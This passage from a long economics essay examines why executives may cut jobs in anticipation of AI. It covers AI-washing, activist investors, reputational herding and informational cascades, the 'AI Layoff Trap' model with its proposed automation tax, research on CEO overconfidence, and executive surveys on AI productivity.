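Social media may add to this. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (Bose, 2026) compared posts by ten technology leaders, investors and AI researchers, including Sam Altman and Satya Nadella, with posts by ten commentators who write more about the harm to workers. The first group's posts about AI or layoffs received about three times as much engagement on average, and adjusting for follower count reduced the gap only slightly. However, the sample was 96 posts, and a similar comparison on Reddit found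 no such difference. Bose also didn't study what executives read or how it affects them, so the results are at most a reason to suspect that executives see more success stories than failures.

An executive could also know the average and reasonably ignore it. Block was growing quickly and could point to engineers producing more code with AI. A company in a similar position might expect investors to treat it like Block rather than like the indebted companies in Goldman's sample. The potential gain is also much larger than the potential loss. A chief executive with $5 million in shares would lose $100,000 if the price fell by 2% and gain $1 million if it rose by 20%. If the chance of the rise is 10% and the chance of the fall is 90%, the expected gain is only $10,000, which is a weak incentive to dismiss thousands of people. An executive who thought the two outcomes equally likely would expect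 to gain $450,000.

There is little direct evidence of what executives believe. Ma, a professor of business administration at the University of Pittsburgh, writes that managers expect both AI investment and job cuts to raise the company's value, and that after spending heavily on AI they are under pressure to show a return. The Fortune journalist Geoff Colvin, whom Clifford quotes, said that having fewer employees was becoming "a badge of honor" among the heads of the largest US companies. These are informed impressions, and researchers would get much better evidence by asking executives to predict how the share price will react to an AI-driven job cut and comparing their answers with what happens.

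The belief that investors will reward a job cut is at least plausible, while the claim that they usually do is less plausible. But this belief probably affects how executives explain layoffs more than whether they make them.

### Why AI is an attractive explanation

Investors use the reason a company gives for layoffs to judge its future profit. Take the company from the earlier example, which earns $100 million and cuts its payroll by $40 million. If AI takes over the work and sales hold up, profit rises to $140 million. If the company is cutting because it expects to lose $40 million of sales, with no other savings, profit stays at $100 million. Overhiring is a more awkward reason to give because, even if the savings are real, management has to admit a mistake. An executive who attributes the layoffs to AI avoids signaling weaker sales or admitting a mistake, and also appears to be keeping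 up with the technology.

Investors' reactions make AI-washing tempting. In CFO Brew's *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear* (November 2026), Wharton management professor Peter Cappelli said some of the talk about AI in layoff announcements was just spin: "It's the kind of thing investors want to hear." Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, likewise described AI as an excuse for cutting expenses.

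Economists say a signal is credible only when it is harder to send falsely than truthfully. Employers can learn something about an applicant from a degree, for example, because a less able student would find it harder to earn. But any company can attribute layoffs to AI in a press release, whether or not it has a working system. Once investors realize this, they discount the explanation, and honest companies lose some of the credit they deserve. This fits well with Goldman's finding that investors sold companies' shares despite the good reasons the companies gave for their layoffs.

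### Who alleges AI-washing

According to Bose, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman has acknowledged that technology executives often use AI as cover for layoffs they would have made anyway. Altman knows many of these executives, but he also sells AI, so he has an interest in playing down the jobs it destroys. Forrester argued in January 2026 that many companies announcing AI-related layoffs had no mature AI application ready to do the work. TechSpot likewise described executives who presented layoffs as a step toward an AI future while the automation they cited was still experimental or unfinished.

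Forrester and TechSpot show something slightly different from Altman's claim, since a company whose AI isn't ready may still sincerely expect it to be ready soon. Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026) addresses motive directly, reporting that nearly six in ten companies admit to describing layoffs or hiring slowdowns as AI-driven when the real reason is financial. That figure is secondhand and includes hiring slowdowns, so it doesn't show that six in ten job cuts attributed to AI are mislabeled.

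Block also came under suspicion within days of announcing its job cuts. Bloomberg Law's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) described deep cynicism about companies that use fear of AI to disguise ordinary cost-cutting.

### Telling a true account from AI-washing

A company that truthfully attributes layoffs to AI should be able to name the tasks AI has taken over and show that AI was doing them before the employees left. The layoffs should be concentrated among people who did those tasks. The amount of work completed and the error rate should then hold steady without new contractors or an offshore team. The claim is also more believable if the company has no other obvious reason to cut jobs, such as falling sales or rising interest costs. Most of this information is available inside the company, but outsiders seldom see it.

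Block does reasonably well on some of these points. Its business was accelerating, so weak demand is an unlikely explanation for the cut, and Ahuja could cite higher output per engineer. However, Ahuja also said that some of the automation was nearly fully rolled out while other parts were "earlier in their maturity." More code per engineer is also weak evidence that AI can replace people in other departments, and it was unclear at first which employees would lose their jobs. The cut seems to be based partly on what AI could already do and partly on what Block expected it to do later. Overhiring could still have contributed, since a company can have both useful AI and too many employees.

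If AI-washing is common, the argument that firms cut too early is weaker. A company that hired too many people in 2021 can let them go without AI, so its cut doesn't depend on the technology working, even if its press release misleadingly credits AI. The companies at risk are those whose executives are cutting jobs because they expect AI to do the work. The two groups may overlap, though, because an executive who has promised investors savings from AI may feel obliged to make a second round of cuts to deliver them.

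### Pressure from activist investors

Some investors demand job cuts before a company announces any. An activist investor buys a stake in a company and campaigns for changes, sometimes in public. Two well-known campaigns against technology companies came in late 2022, before companies began to cite AI for large layoffs. In October, Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital published an open letter urging Meta to cut its headcount expenses by at least 20%. Meta announced 11,000 job cuts about two weeks later. In November, Christopher Hohn's fund TCI told Alphabet that it had too many employees and paid them too much. Alphabet announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023, and Hohn then called for further cuts.

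The timing doesn't prove that the letters caused the cuts, since both companies had hired very quickly and their growth had slowed. But Meta's shares nearly tripled in 2023, so well before Block's layoffs, executives had a memorable example of a share price rising after job cuts. As with Block, other factors may have contributed to the rise, including a recovery in advertising and in technology shares generally.

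Both investors thought the companies were overstaffed, which managers can check against current workloads. Neither argued that AI could do the work of the people who would leave. Such pressure can push a company to cut jobs whether or not its AI is ready, and most of it probably never becomes public. Dorsey was not responding to any such campaign in the announcement, but he still said that a smaller Block would have room to grow without constantly reacting to market pressures.

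## Why executives follow other firms

When Jack Dorsey announced Block's job cut, he predicted that most companies would follow. They might do so for three reasons. An executive may copy rivals to protect their own reputation, because a shared mistake is easier to forgive. An executive may also take rivals' cuts as evidence that AI works. Or rivals may have lowered their costs by cutting staff, so that a company that keeps its staff can no longer match their prices. *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2001) sorts explanations of herding in much the same way.

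Shareholders can lose money when executives copy other firms to protect their own reputations. Learning from rivals and keeping up with rivals' costs, however, are part of what shareholders pay executives to do.

### Protecting a reputation

Reputational herding means copying others because failing alone harms one's reputation more than failing together. The standard model, from *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990), shows that managers may rationally ignore their own good information and imitate other managers, even though this harms society.

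In the model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Some managers are able and others are not, but nobody knows which are which, including the managers themselves. Able managers all get the same useful signal about whether the investment will pay off, while the others get noise. Observers judge each manager's ability by the decision the manager made and how it turned out.

Take two chief executives who must each decide whether AI is ready to replace part of the staff. Suppose half of all executives are able. The able ones share one reading of the technology, which is right 80% of the time, and the others in effect toss a coin. Assume for now that each executive acts on their own reading. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an executive is able, given how things turned out:

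$$P(\text{able}\mid\text{outcome}) = \frac{P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{able})\,P(\text{able})}{P(\text{outcome})}$$

Suppose both executives turn out to be right. If both are able, the chance of that was 0.80, because they share one reading. It was 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40 if only one is able, and 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 if neither is. The four combinations of ability are equally likely beforehand, so the chance that a given executive is able is the sum for the two combinations where that executive is able, divided by the sum for all four. That is (0.80 + 0.40) / (0.80 + 0.40 + 0.40 + 0.25) = 1.20 / 1.85, or about 0.65. The other outcomes work the same way.

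| Outcome | Both able | Only this executive able | Only the peer able | Neither able | Chance this executive is able |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.20 / 1.85 = 0.65 |
| Both wrong | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 / 0.65 = 0.46 |
| Right alone | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 / 0.75 = 0.53 |
| Wrong alone | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 / 0.75 = 0.13 |

An executive who starts with a rating of 0.50 falls to 0.46 after being wrong along with a peer, but to 0.13 after being wrong alone. Able executives share one reading, so they never disagree with each other. If two executives disagree, at least one was guessing, and observers will suspect the one who was wrong. An executive who is right alone also ends up with a lower rating than one who is right along with a peer.

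Now suppose the first executive has cut jobs, but the second has run a trial that suggests AI isn't ready. Neither has reason to think the other less able, so the cut is equally likely to be right or wrong. If the second executive waits, their expected rating is 0.33, the average of 0.53 if the cut is wrong and 0.13 if it is right. If they copy the cut, it is 0.56, the average of 0.65 if the cut is right and 0.46 if it is wrong. They would have to be 88% sure the cut was wrong for waiting to be better for their reputation.

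Observers might know that the second executive would have copied the first in any case. They then learn nothing from the copying, and the rating stays at 0.50. That is still better than 0.33, and the executive would now have to be 92% sure to prefer waiting. Nobody in this example can be that sure, since even an executive who knew they were able would be right only 80% of the time.

The result depends on able executives making the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, an executive's rating would be 0.62 after being right and 0.29 after being wrong, whatever the peer did, so sharing a mistake with the peer would not protect the executive's reputation. Shared mistakes seem likely with AI because executives watch the same vendors' demonstrations and read the same consultants' reports, and a misleading demonstration can fool able executives too. The model also leaves out money, which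 may matter more than reputation to an executive with a large shareholding.

Reputational herding can prevent job cuts as easily as cause them, which is a more serious problem for the premise. If the first executive had kept the staff, the second would have kept them too, even after a trial that showed AI could do the work. The fear of standing apart therefore leads to early cuts only where executives think their peers are cutting. It also can't explain the first cut, because the first executive to decide has nobody to copy.

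### Learning from other companies

An executive who cares only about making the right decision may still copy others. When people decide one after another and can see earlier choices but not the information behind them, it can become rational for them to ignore their own information. Economists call this an informational cascade.

Suppose AI is equally likely to be ready or not, and each company runs its own trial, which gives the right answer 70% of the time. The first two companies' trials succeed, so both cut jobs. The third company's trial fails. Its executive can infer two successes from the two cuts, and one of them cancels out the failure. That leaves one success, so the chance that AI is ready is 70%, and the third company cuts jobs despite its own result.

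The fourth company knows that the third would have cut jobs regardless of its own evidence, so it learns nothing from that decision and faces the same choice. A hundred companies could follow based on the results of only two trials.

If companies follow their own trial whenever the evidence is evenly balanced, the chance that they all settle on the wrong decision is about 16%. Two trials in a row are both wrong with probability 0.09 and both right with probability 0.49. If they conflict, the evidence is balanced and the process starts again, so the overall chance is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49). An executive who relied on a single trial would be wrong 30% of the time, so copying makes sense for each company. But if all hundred companies had published their trials, they would almost certainly have made the right decision.

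In *Herding through booms and busts*, Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023) apply this idea to new technologies whose quality nobody knows yet. Investors in their model consider both their own information and what others invest, which can produce a boom followed by a bust when the technology is unproductive.

An information cascade should be easier to stop than reputational herding. Executives in a cascade want to know whether AI works, so a credible published trial or a well-known company rehiring its staff could change their minds. Executives protecting their reputations may believe the trial but keep copying other firms until those firms stop.

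AI-washing makes layoff announcements poor evidence of whether AI is ready. Suppose that half of the companies whose trials fail cut jobs anyway, for other reasons, and credit AI. A company would then announce an AI-driven cut 85% of the time if AI is ready and 65% of the time if it isn't. It would take four announcements, instead of two, to outweigh a failed trial. An executive who takes the announcements at face value will copy the cuts too soon.

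### What executives say they fear

Several surveys have asked chief executives whether they could lose their jobs because of AI. Most of the sponsors sell AI software or advice about AI, so they benefit if executives think they need help.

BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026) covered 2,360 executives in 16 markets, including 640 chief executives. Half of the chief executives said that their job stability depended on "getting AI investments and strategy right by 2026." BCG advises companies on AI strategy. The wording could also refer to either moving too slowly or making an expensive mistake, so it is unclear which worried the executives.

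According to Writer, a company that sells AI agents, the research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed 1,200 top executives and 1,200 employees in the US and Europe on its behalf between December 2025 and January 2026. Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) reported that 64% of chief executives feared losing their job if they failed to lead their company through the transition to AI. But in the same survey, 59% of executives thought that a serious AI failure could lead to a chief executive losing the job, according to Allwork.Space's *69% of Companies Are Cutting Jobs for AI* (2026).

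Fear of being left behind gives executives a reason to cut jobs early, while fear of a serious failure gives them a reason to wait for proof. Many executives probably have both fears.

Surveys for Dataiku, another AI software company, had similar results. In a Harris Poll of 500 chief executives in Europe and the US, 74% said they could lose their job within two years if they didn't deliver measurable gains from AI, according to Fortune (2025). Dataiku's chief executive, Florian Douetteau, took this as a fear of "not doing enough." In a later survey of 900 chief executives, this time about AI failures, 78% said they could lose their job over one by the end of 2026, according to TechObserver's *78% of Global CEOs Fear AI Failures Could Cost Them Their Jobs*.

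None of these results directly tests reputational herding, because the surveys did not ask whether a failure would harm an executive less if rivals had failed in the same way.

BCG asked chief executives how they felt about investing in AI. In the US, 52% were confident that AI would pay off, while 23% felt pressured to act or risk falling behind. The figures were 44% and 26% in the UK, and 76% and 3% in India. BCG also classed about 70% of the chief executives as pragmatists, who invest only when they see clear value and low risk. This is evidence against the idea that executives follow other firms, since most seem to be acting on their own judgment. However, the question was about investment, not job cuts, and executives may be reluctant to admit giving in to pressure.

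Other survey answers fit the premise better. Three quarters of the executives in the Writer survey said their company's AI strategy was "more for show" than a guide for its own staff, as one would expect if executives were managing their reputations. TechObserver reported that 56% of chief executives thought competitors had stronger AI strategies, and that the share confident about deploying AI agents at scale had fallen from 41% to 31% in a year. Executives can see rivals' announcements much more easily than their results, so some are probably overestimating how far behind they are.

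Executives' beliefs about what other firms are doing matter a great deal, but surveys disagree on how many firms are cutting jobs because of AI. Writer reported that 69% of top executives said their company was laying people off because of AI, although its own summary describes these companies as planning layoffs. In KPMG's survey of large US companies, only 9% of chief executives planned to reduce their workforce in 2026 because of AI, 36% expected no change, and the rest expected to hire more, according to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026).

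Part of the gap may come from the samples. Writer's also included smaller and European companies, and was limited to companies that allow generative AI at work. But an executive who only wanted to do what others do would draw opposite conclusions from the two surveys. If KPMG's figure is closer to the truth, the fear of being different from other companies should have kept most large companies from cutting jobs early this year.

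Executives and the people who judge them do not compare companies with a survey average, though. Job cuts like Block's make headlines, while decisions to keep staff do not. BCG's *Split Decisions* (2026), a survey of 351 chief executives and 274 board members, found that more than half of the chief executives wanted their boards to better understand the gap between AI hype and reality. If boards judge what is normal by the headlines, a chief executive who keeps staff may seem unusual even though most others are doing the same.

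### Matching competitors' costs

Competition can force a company to cut jobs even if nobody there cares about reputation. The company in the earlier example has revenue of $1,000 million and costs of $900 million. Suppose an identical rival uses AI to cut payroll by $40 million and lowers its prices by 4%. If the company matches those prices and keeps its staff, its profit falls from $100 million to $60 million. If it also cuts payroll by $40 million, its profit returns to $100 million. Both companies then earn the same profit as before, with fewer employees and lower prices.

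An executive who cuts jobs to match a rival's lower costs is serving shareholders, provided the rival's AI can do the work. If it can't, the rival will have to rehire people or lose customers, and a company that kept its staff may win some of those customers. Cost competition is therefore a poor reason to copy announced job cuts before it is clear that the savings will last.

### The AI Layoff Trap

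In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), Brett Hemenway Falk of the University of Pennsylvania and Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University argue that competition can lead firms to cut too many jobs even if AI works exactly as promised. A company that replaces workers keeps all the savings. But the workers were also customers, and when they spend less, other companies lose most of the sales.

The model has *N* identical firms in one sector. Each firm has *L* tasks and pays a wage $w$ for each task that a person does. AI does a task equally well and saves the firm $s$. Firm *i* chooses the share of its tasks to automate, $\alpha_i$. Fitting AI into the business gets harder as that share grows, and $k$ measures this friction.

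Workers spend a fraction $\lambda$ of their income on the sector's products. Those who lose their jobs recover a fraction $\eta$ of their lost income, through new jobs or government support, for example. Each automated task therefore reduces the sector's sales by $\ell = \lambda(1-\eta)w$. The firms share the sector's sales equally, so each of them bears $1/N$ of this loss. The profit of firm *i* is

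$$\pi_i = \Pi_0 + L\left[s\alpha_i - \frac{k}{2}\alpha_i^2 - \frac{\ell}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\alpha_j\right]$$

where $\Pi_0$ is its profit if nobody automates. Each firm automates until one more task would save no more than it costs in friction and in the firm's own share of lost sales. If the firms decided together, they would count all of the lost sales. The equilibrium rate and the cooperative rate are

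$$\alpha^{NE} = \frac{s-\ell/N}{k}, \qquad \alpha^{CO} = \frac{s-\ell}{k}$$

as long as both lie between 0 and 1. The gap between them is $\ell(1-1/N)/k$. It is zero for a monopolist, which bears all of the lost sales itself, and it grows with the number of firms.

Suppose AI does a task for 30% of the wage, saving 0.7 wages. Workers spend half of their income in the sector and recover 30% of the income they lose, so each automated task costs the sector 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 wages in sales. There are five firms, and friction equals one wage. Each firm bears a fifth of the lost sales, or 0.07 wages, so it automates 0.70 − 0.07 = 63% of its tasks. Together, the firms would earn the most if each automated 0.70 − 0.35 = 35%.

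The table shows how one firm's profit changes compared with no automation anywhere, as a percentage of its original wage bill.

| | The other four automate 35% | The other four automate 63% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | +6.1% | −1.7% |
| This firm automates 63% | +10.0% | +2.2% |

Each firm gains 3.9% of its wage bill by choosing 63% over 35%, whatever the other firms do. All five therefore choose 63%, and each gains 2.2% instead of the 6.1% it would have gained if all had stopped at 35%. An agreement to stop at 35% wouldn't last unless someone could enforce it, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

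This model assumes that the AI does the work and that every executive knows how many sales will be lost because of the layoffs. Each cut is justified for the firm that makes it, but the total is too high for all of them. Better evidence wouldn't change their decisions, so the model doesn't support the claim that firms cut more jobs than their evidence justifies.

The firms aren't copying one another either, because each would automate 63% of its tasks no matter how much its rivals automated. Falk and Tsoukalas come closer to modeling the fear of falling behind in an extension where AI also produces more per task than a person does. Each firm can then take sales from rivals by automating more than they do. Since all the firms try this, none gains market share, but they all automate even more than they would without the extension.

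### Whether laid-off workers are the customers

The example assumes that workers spend half of their income on their own sector's products. This is far too high for almost any single industry. A software engineer, for example, spends very little of their salary on software. If workers spent 2% of their income in the sector, each automated task would reduce the sector's sales by 0.014 wages. The five firms would then automate 69.7% of their tasks, compared with 68.6% if they cooperated, so the trap would hardly matter.

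Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a single-sector analysis understates the problem, because layoffs in one sector reduce spending in all of them. Their reply is reasonable, and the assumption is more realistic for the whole economy, where most of what workers spend does go to some firm. But at that scale, the outcome depends more on what happens to laid-off workers afterwards and who spends the money firms save.

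If laid-off workers recover all of their income, the gap disappears. If they move to better-paid jobs, firms automate too little, because rivals get part of the benefit from the workers' higher spending. Falk and Tsoukalas expect workers to recover less than they lose, as they did in earlier waves of displacement. But they acknowledge that displacement hasn't yet reached the scale their model needs, and they describe the trap as a vulnerability rather than a current crisis. US unemployment was 4% in November, so the trap is unlikely to explain much about this year's job cuts.

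Spending by the firms' owners doesn't close the gap either. In the example, if owners spent half their profits in the sector, the firms would still automate 58% of their tasks, well above the cooperative rate of 35%.

Lower prices are another possible answer. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht criticizes a different account, a Citrini Research scenario in which layoffs and falling spending reinforce each other with "no natural brake." He replies that prices are the brake, because when supply rises, prices fall and people buy more. In Falk and Tsoukalas' model, firms' revenue depends on how much money people spend, so lower prices do not restore it. But customers get more for their money, and Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare understates this gain.

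### The automation tax and its critics

Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task equal to the loss that it imposes on other firms:

$$\tau^* = \ell\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

In the example, the tax is 0.28 wages per automated task. It reduces the saving per task from 0.70 to 0.42 wages, so each firm automates 0.42 − 0.07 = 35% of its tasks, which is the cooperative rate. If the government returned the revenue to the firms as a lump sum, each would gain the full 6.1% of its wage bill. If it kept the revenue, each firm would pay 9.8% of its wage bill in tax and end up worse off than if nobody had automated, so firms would have good reason to oppose the tax.

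The tax authority would also have to know which tasks AI does. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll records, purchasing records and audits. That would be difficult because the tax would give companies a reason to play down AI's part in a cut, the opposite of AI-washing. Falk and Tsoukalas also warn that a country that introduced the tax alone might drive automation abroad.

In the model, a universal basic income doesn't reduce automation, because everyone receives the same payment whether or not they have a job. Scott Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, replied that this result follows from how the model defines basic income. He argues that a basic income would help people recover more of their lost income by giving them time to retrain, start businesses or hold out for a better job. The model does imply that recovering more income would narrow the gap. Santens' main evidence is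 a study of Alaska's yearly payment to residents, which found no effect on overall employment and some increase in part-time work. The study doesn't show that laid-off workers would recover more of their pay. Falk and Tsoukalas caution that their result doesn't apply to every form of basic income.

Santens also objects to treating automation like pollution. He thinks the harm comes from making people's income depend on their jobs, and would use the tax to fund payments to everyone. His later essay, *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All* (Santens, 2026), proposes letting companies avoid the tax by sharing the gains from AI, for example through lower prices or a four-day week at full pay.

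John Ganz, who writes the newsletter Unpopular Front, considers the tax too mild. He sees the trap as a version of Marx's idea that competition coerces firms, and would prefer society to coordinate investment. He also draws on the economist James Crotty, who argued that firms often invest heavily in a technology they doubt because they fear what will happen if competitors do so first. Crotty's argument describes the premise better than the trap does, because his firms invest even though they are unsure whether the technology will be profitable.

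Other economists have found reasons why firms might automate too slowly. In *Training Your Replacement*, Gans and Landry (2026) point out that an AI system often has to learn a job from the person who does it, who can obstruct the training, for example by leaving out context the system needs. If the job ends once the training is complete, the threat of dismissal is weaker, so the firm has to pay the worker more. As a result, firms that pay only wages may train AI more slowly and adopt it less often than would be efficient. A credible bonus for completing the training would solve this.

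Gans and Landry give the example of Meta. In April 2026, while cutting about 10% of its workforce, Meta installed software that recorded employees' keystrokes and mouse movements as training data. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against the program, and by June Meta had scaled it back. A company that announces job cuts in anticipation of AI may meet similar resistance, because it still needs its employees to teach the system their work.

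## Overconfidence in what the technology can do

An executive with no bonus at stake and no interest in what rivals do may still cut jobs too early because they overestimate what AI can do. The fourth premise of the argument is that executives often make this mistake.

### Three forms of overconfidence

Researchers have used the word "overconfidence" for three different errors, which Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, set apart. Suppose a company wants AI to answer its customers' questions:

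- **Overestimation** is rating performance too high. The chief executive expects AI to resolve 80% of the questions, and it resolves 50%.
- **Overplacement** is rating oneself too high against others. The chief executive expects to get more out of the software than rivals who have the same software and equally good data.
- **Overprecision** is being too sure. The chief executive is certain that AI will resolve between 75% and 85% of the questions, when the evidence is consistent with anything from 40% to 90%.

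These errors do not always go together. Moore and Healy found that on difficult tasks, people overestimate how well they did but also think they did worse than others. On easy tasks they do the opposite. Replacing staff with AI is difficult, so an executive may well expect too much from it and also believe that competitors are ahead. Both beliefs are reasons to cut jobs sooner. In one of the Dataiku surveys, more than half of the chief executives thought that competitors had stronger AI strategies.

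Overprecision is the error that researchers have measured most directly in executives. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration*, collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns, each with a range that the executive was 80% sure would contain the actual return. The actual return fell within the range only 36% of the time. Executives who were too sure about the market were also too sure about their own firms' prospects. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, found that finance chiefs' market forecasts were much less reliable than the finance chiefs thought, though on average they were neither too high nor too low.

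Being too sure of a forecast can lead to a bad cut even if the forecast is right on average. Suppose a company has 100 employees, and AI will take over somewhere between 10% and 50% of their work, most likely 30%. An executive who knows how wide the range is might cut in stages. One who is sure of the 30% lets 30 people go at once, and if AI then takes over only 10% of the work, 70 people have to do the work of 90.

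Luck affects how any one job cut turns out, so a single result is weak evidence of whether the executive was overconfident. Overconfidence can be detected over many forecasts, because someone who is 80% sure each time should be right about 80% of the time.

### Two chief executives who make the same cut

Suppose two chief executives see the same vendor's demonstration, and each cuts 30% of their company's staff and announces that AI will take over the work. One is convinced that AI can do it, while the other privately thinks it can't but expects a higher bonus and share price.

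The executive who believes in the technology is overconfident, since a vendor's demonstration is weak evidence for a cut of this size. The executive who doubts it may have judged it correctly. The doubter's cut is an agency problem, and using AI to explain it is AI-washing. If AI improves quickly enough, both companies may prosper, and the two executives will look equally farsighted.

Some evidence could separate them:

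- The believer should be happy to keep shares in the company, while the doubter should want to sell before the damage shows.
- The believer's private budget should match the public promise. The doubter's may include money for contractors or rehiring, although a careful executive who believes in the technology might set some aside too.
- The believer has little to fear from an independent trial and may only object to the delay. The doubter has reason to avoid a trial because it would leave a record.
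- If the board offered to replace this year's bonus with shares that vest in five years, the believer should accept readily and still make the cut. The doubter would lose much of the reason for making it.

The board could see most of this, but outsiders could see only the share dealings. Real executives are also harder to classify, because someone who gains from a belief has a motive to find the demonstration convincing.

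### Stock options as a measure of overconfidence

Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, identified overconfident chief executives by how they handled their own stock options. These options give an executive the right to buy company shares at a fixed price, typically for ten years. A chief executive's wealth and career already depend heavily on the company, so once the share price is far above the option price, it is usually prudent to exercise the option and invest the money elsewhere. A chief executive who keeps waiting is betting that the shares will continue to rise.

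The best-known version of the measure, called Longholder, classifies chief executives as overconfident if they ever held an option until its last year. In data on 477 large US companies from 1980 to 1994, 85 of 661 chief executives met this definition. They put large gains at risk by waiting, since the median share price was about three and a half times the exercise price when these options entered their final year.

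Malmendier and Tate examined chief executives who still held options after five years, even though the shares were worth at least 67% more than the option price. These executives might have had good private information about their companies, but on average they did no better than if they had cashed in and bought an index fund, and they beat the index only 46% of the time.

Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, checked the Longholder measure of overconfidence against a consulting firm's four-hour interviews with candidates for top jobs. Those who later became Longholders had scored lower on listening, openness to criticism and analytical skills. One would expect such scores from overconfident people, and from people who are easily impressed by a demonstration. However, only 67 of the candidates went on to lead public companies, and nine of those were Longholders.

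Malmendier and Tate then asked how overconfidence affects investment. In their model, an investment of $I$ returns $R(I)$, but the chief executive overestimates the return by a proportion $\Delta$. With enough cash, the chief executive invests until the last dollar seems to earn exactly a dollar:

$$R'(I)\,(1+\Delta) = 1$$

Suppose an investment of $I$ returns $R(I) = 20\sqrt{I}$, both in millions of dollars. A chief executive who estimates returns accurately invests $100 million, gets back $200 million and gains $100 million. One who overestimates returns by 20% invests $144 million, gets back $240 million and gains $96 million, which is only $4 million less despite 44% more spending. But one who thinks returns are twice as high as they are invests $400 million, gets back $400 million and gains nothing.

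Overconfident chief executives also think that investors undervalue their companies, so they are reluctant to raise money by selling new shares. Investment should then depend more on how much cash the company has. Malmendier and Tate found this pattern, and it was strongest in companies that rely on selling shares to raise money. They also considered whether chief executives exercised their stock options late because they tolerated risk, but risk-tolerant chief executives should be more willing to borrow, which would make cash matter less.

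Nobody seems to have tested this in the case of AI, but it suggests another reason for early cuts. An executive who is sure that AI will pay off and doesn't want to issue shares can raise the cash by cutting payroll. This would be an honest version of cutting jobs to free money for AI spending.

The findings also show limits to what a company can achieve by changing executives' pay. Malmendier and Tate point out that overconfident managers may invest badly even when their interests match those of shareholders.

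### When overconfidence helps a company

Shareholders may sometimes be better off with an overconfident chief executive. Hirshleifer, Teoh and Low (2012), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, studied US companies from 1993 to 2003. Those with overconfident chief executives invested more in innovation and obtained more patents and patent citations, even when they spent the same amount on research and development. Their share returns were more volatile, but Hirshleifer and colleagues found no link between overconfidence and lower sales, return on assets or market value relative to assets.

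One explanation is that most managers are too cautious. A failed project can end a manager's career, while shareholders can spread their money over many companies. Overconfidence may offset this caution. By the same reasoning, an executive who overrates AI may adopt it at a sensible time, while one who judges it accurately may wait too long.

This result is less reassuring for job cuts. The additional innovation appeared only in innovative industries, so the finding may apply to a software company but not to an insurer. A failed research project also usually leaves the existing business intact, whereas a mistaken job cut removes people who were running it. Hirshleifer and colleagues contrast their result with earlier evidence that investors react worse to acquisitions by overconfident chief executives, perhaps because such executives overestimate how well they can control a wider business.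 A large job cut based on AI has something in common with both innovation and acquisitions, because the company is trying out a new technology while reorganizing departments that the chief executive may not know well.

### The finding that 90% of executives saw no productivity gain

The most widely quoted evidence for the fourth premise is that about 90% of executives say AI has not raised productivity at their companies. The figure comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Ma attributed it to the Atlanta Federal Reserve, which ran the US part of the survey. An earlier abstract by Yotzov and colleagues gave the figure as "over 80%," which is why both figures circulate.

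The survey asked how AI had affected sales per employee over the past three years. On average across the four countries, 89% of firms reported no effect. The average gain was 0.29%. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, about five times as much.

The 89% includes firms that didn't use AI. About 31% of firms didn't use it, and if none of them reported an effect, roughly one in six of the firms that did use it saw a change. Sales per employee can also miss time savings. If AI helps an accountant finish a report by Wednesday instead of Friday, sales don't rise unless the accountant uses the saved time for something customers pay for.

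Even so, the answers are hard to reconcile with what companies tell investors. Fortune reported that 374 companies in the S&P 500 mentioned AI on earnings calls and that most described their experience with it as entirely positive.

The forecasts themselves don't seem to reflect overconfidence in the technology. Across the four countries, 63% of firms expected AI to have no effect on their employment over the next three years, and only 8% expected it to reduce employment by more than 5%. The average expected reduction was 0.7%. Some UK firms were asked a follow-up question, and they expected about two thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people rather than from more people leaving. If the fourth premise is about the average executive, this survey is evidence against it.

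The premise may still be true of the few executives who expect AI to replace many employees. Yotzov and colleagues compared the forecasts that executives in their panels made for their own firms with the firms' actual growth. Firms with higher forecasts did grow faster, but when forecasts of employment growth differed by ten percentage points, actual growth differed by only about five on average. Extreme forecasts therefore tended to be too extreme, and an executive who plans to cut 30% of staff because of AI is making an extreme forecast.

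### The survey behind the 502,000 job cuts

Fortune (2026) reported in March that 44% of finance chiefs planned some AI-related job cuts, amounting to about 502,000 jobs in 2026, nine times the 55,000 layoffs attributed to AI the year before. Fortune's source was *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 750 US executives, most of them finance chiefs, that ran from November 11, 2025, to mid-January 2026.

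Neither figure measures planned job cuts. The 44% comes from an open question about which roles AI would replace. Half of the firms said none, 6% were unsure, and 44% said AI would replace at least some. A company can replace a role without dismissing anyone, for example by moving the employee to other work.

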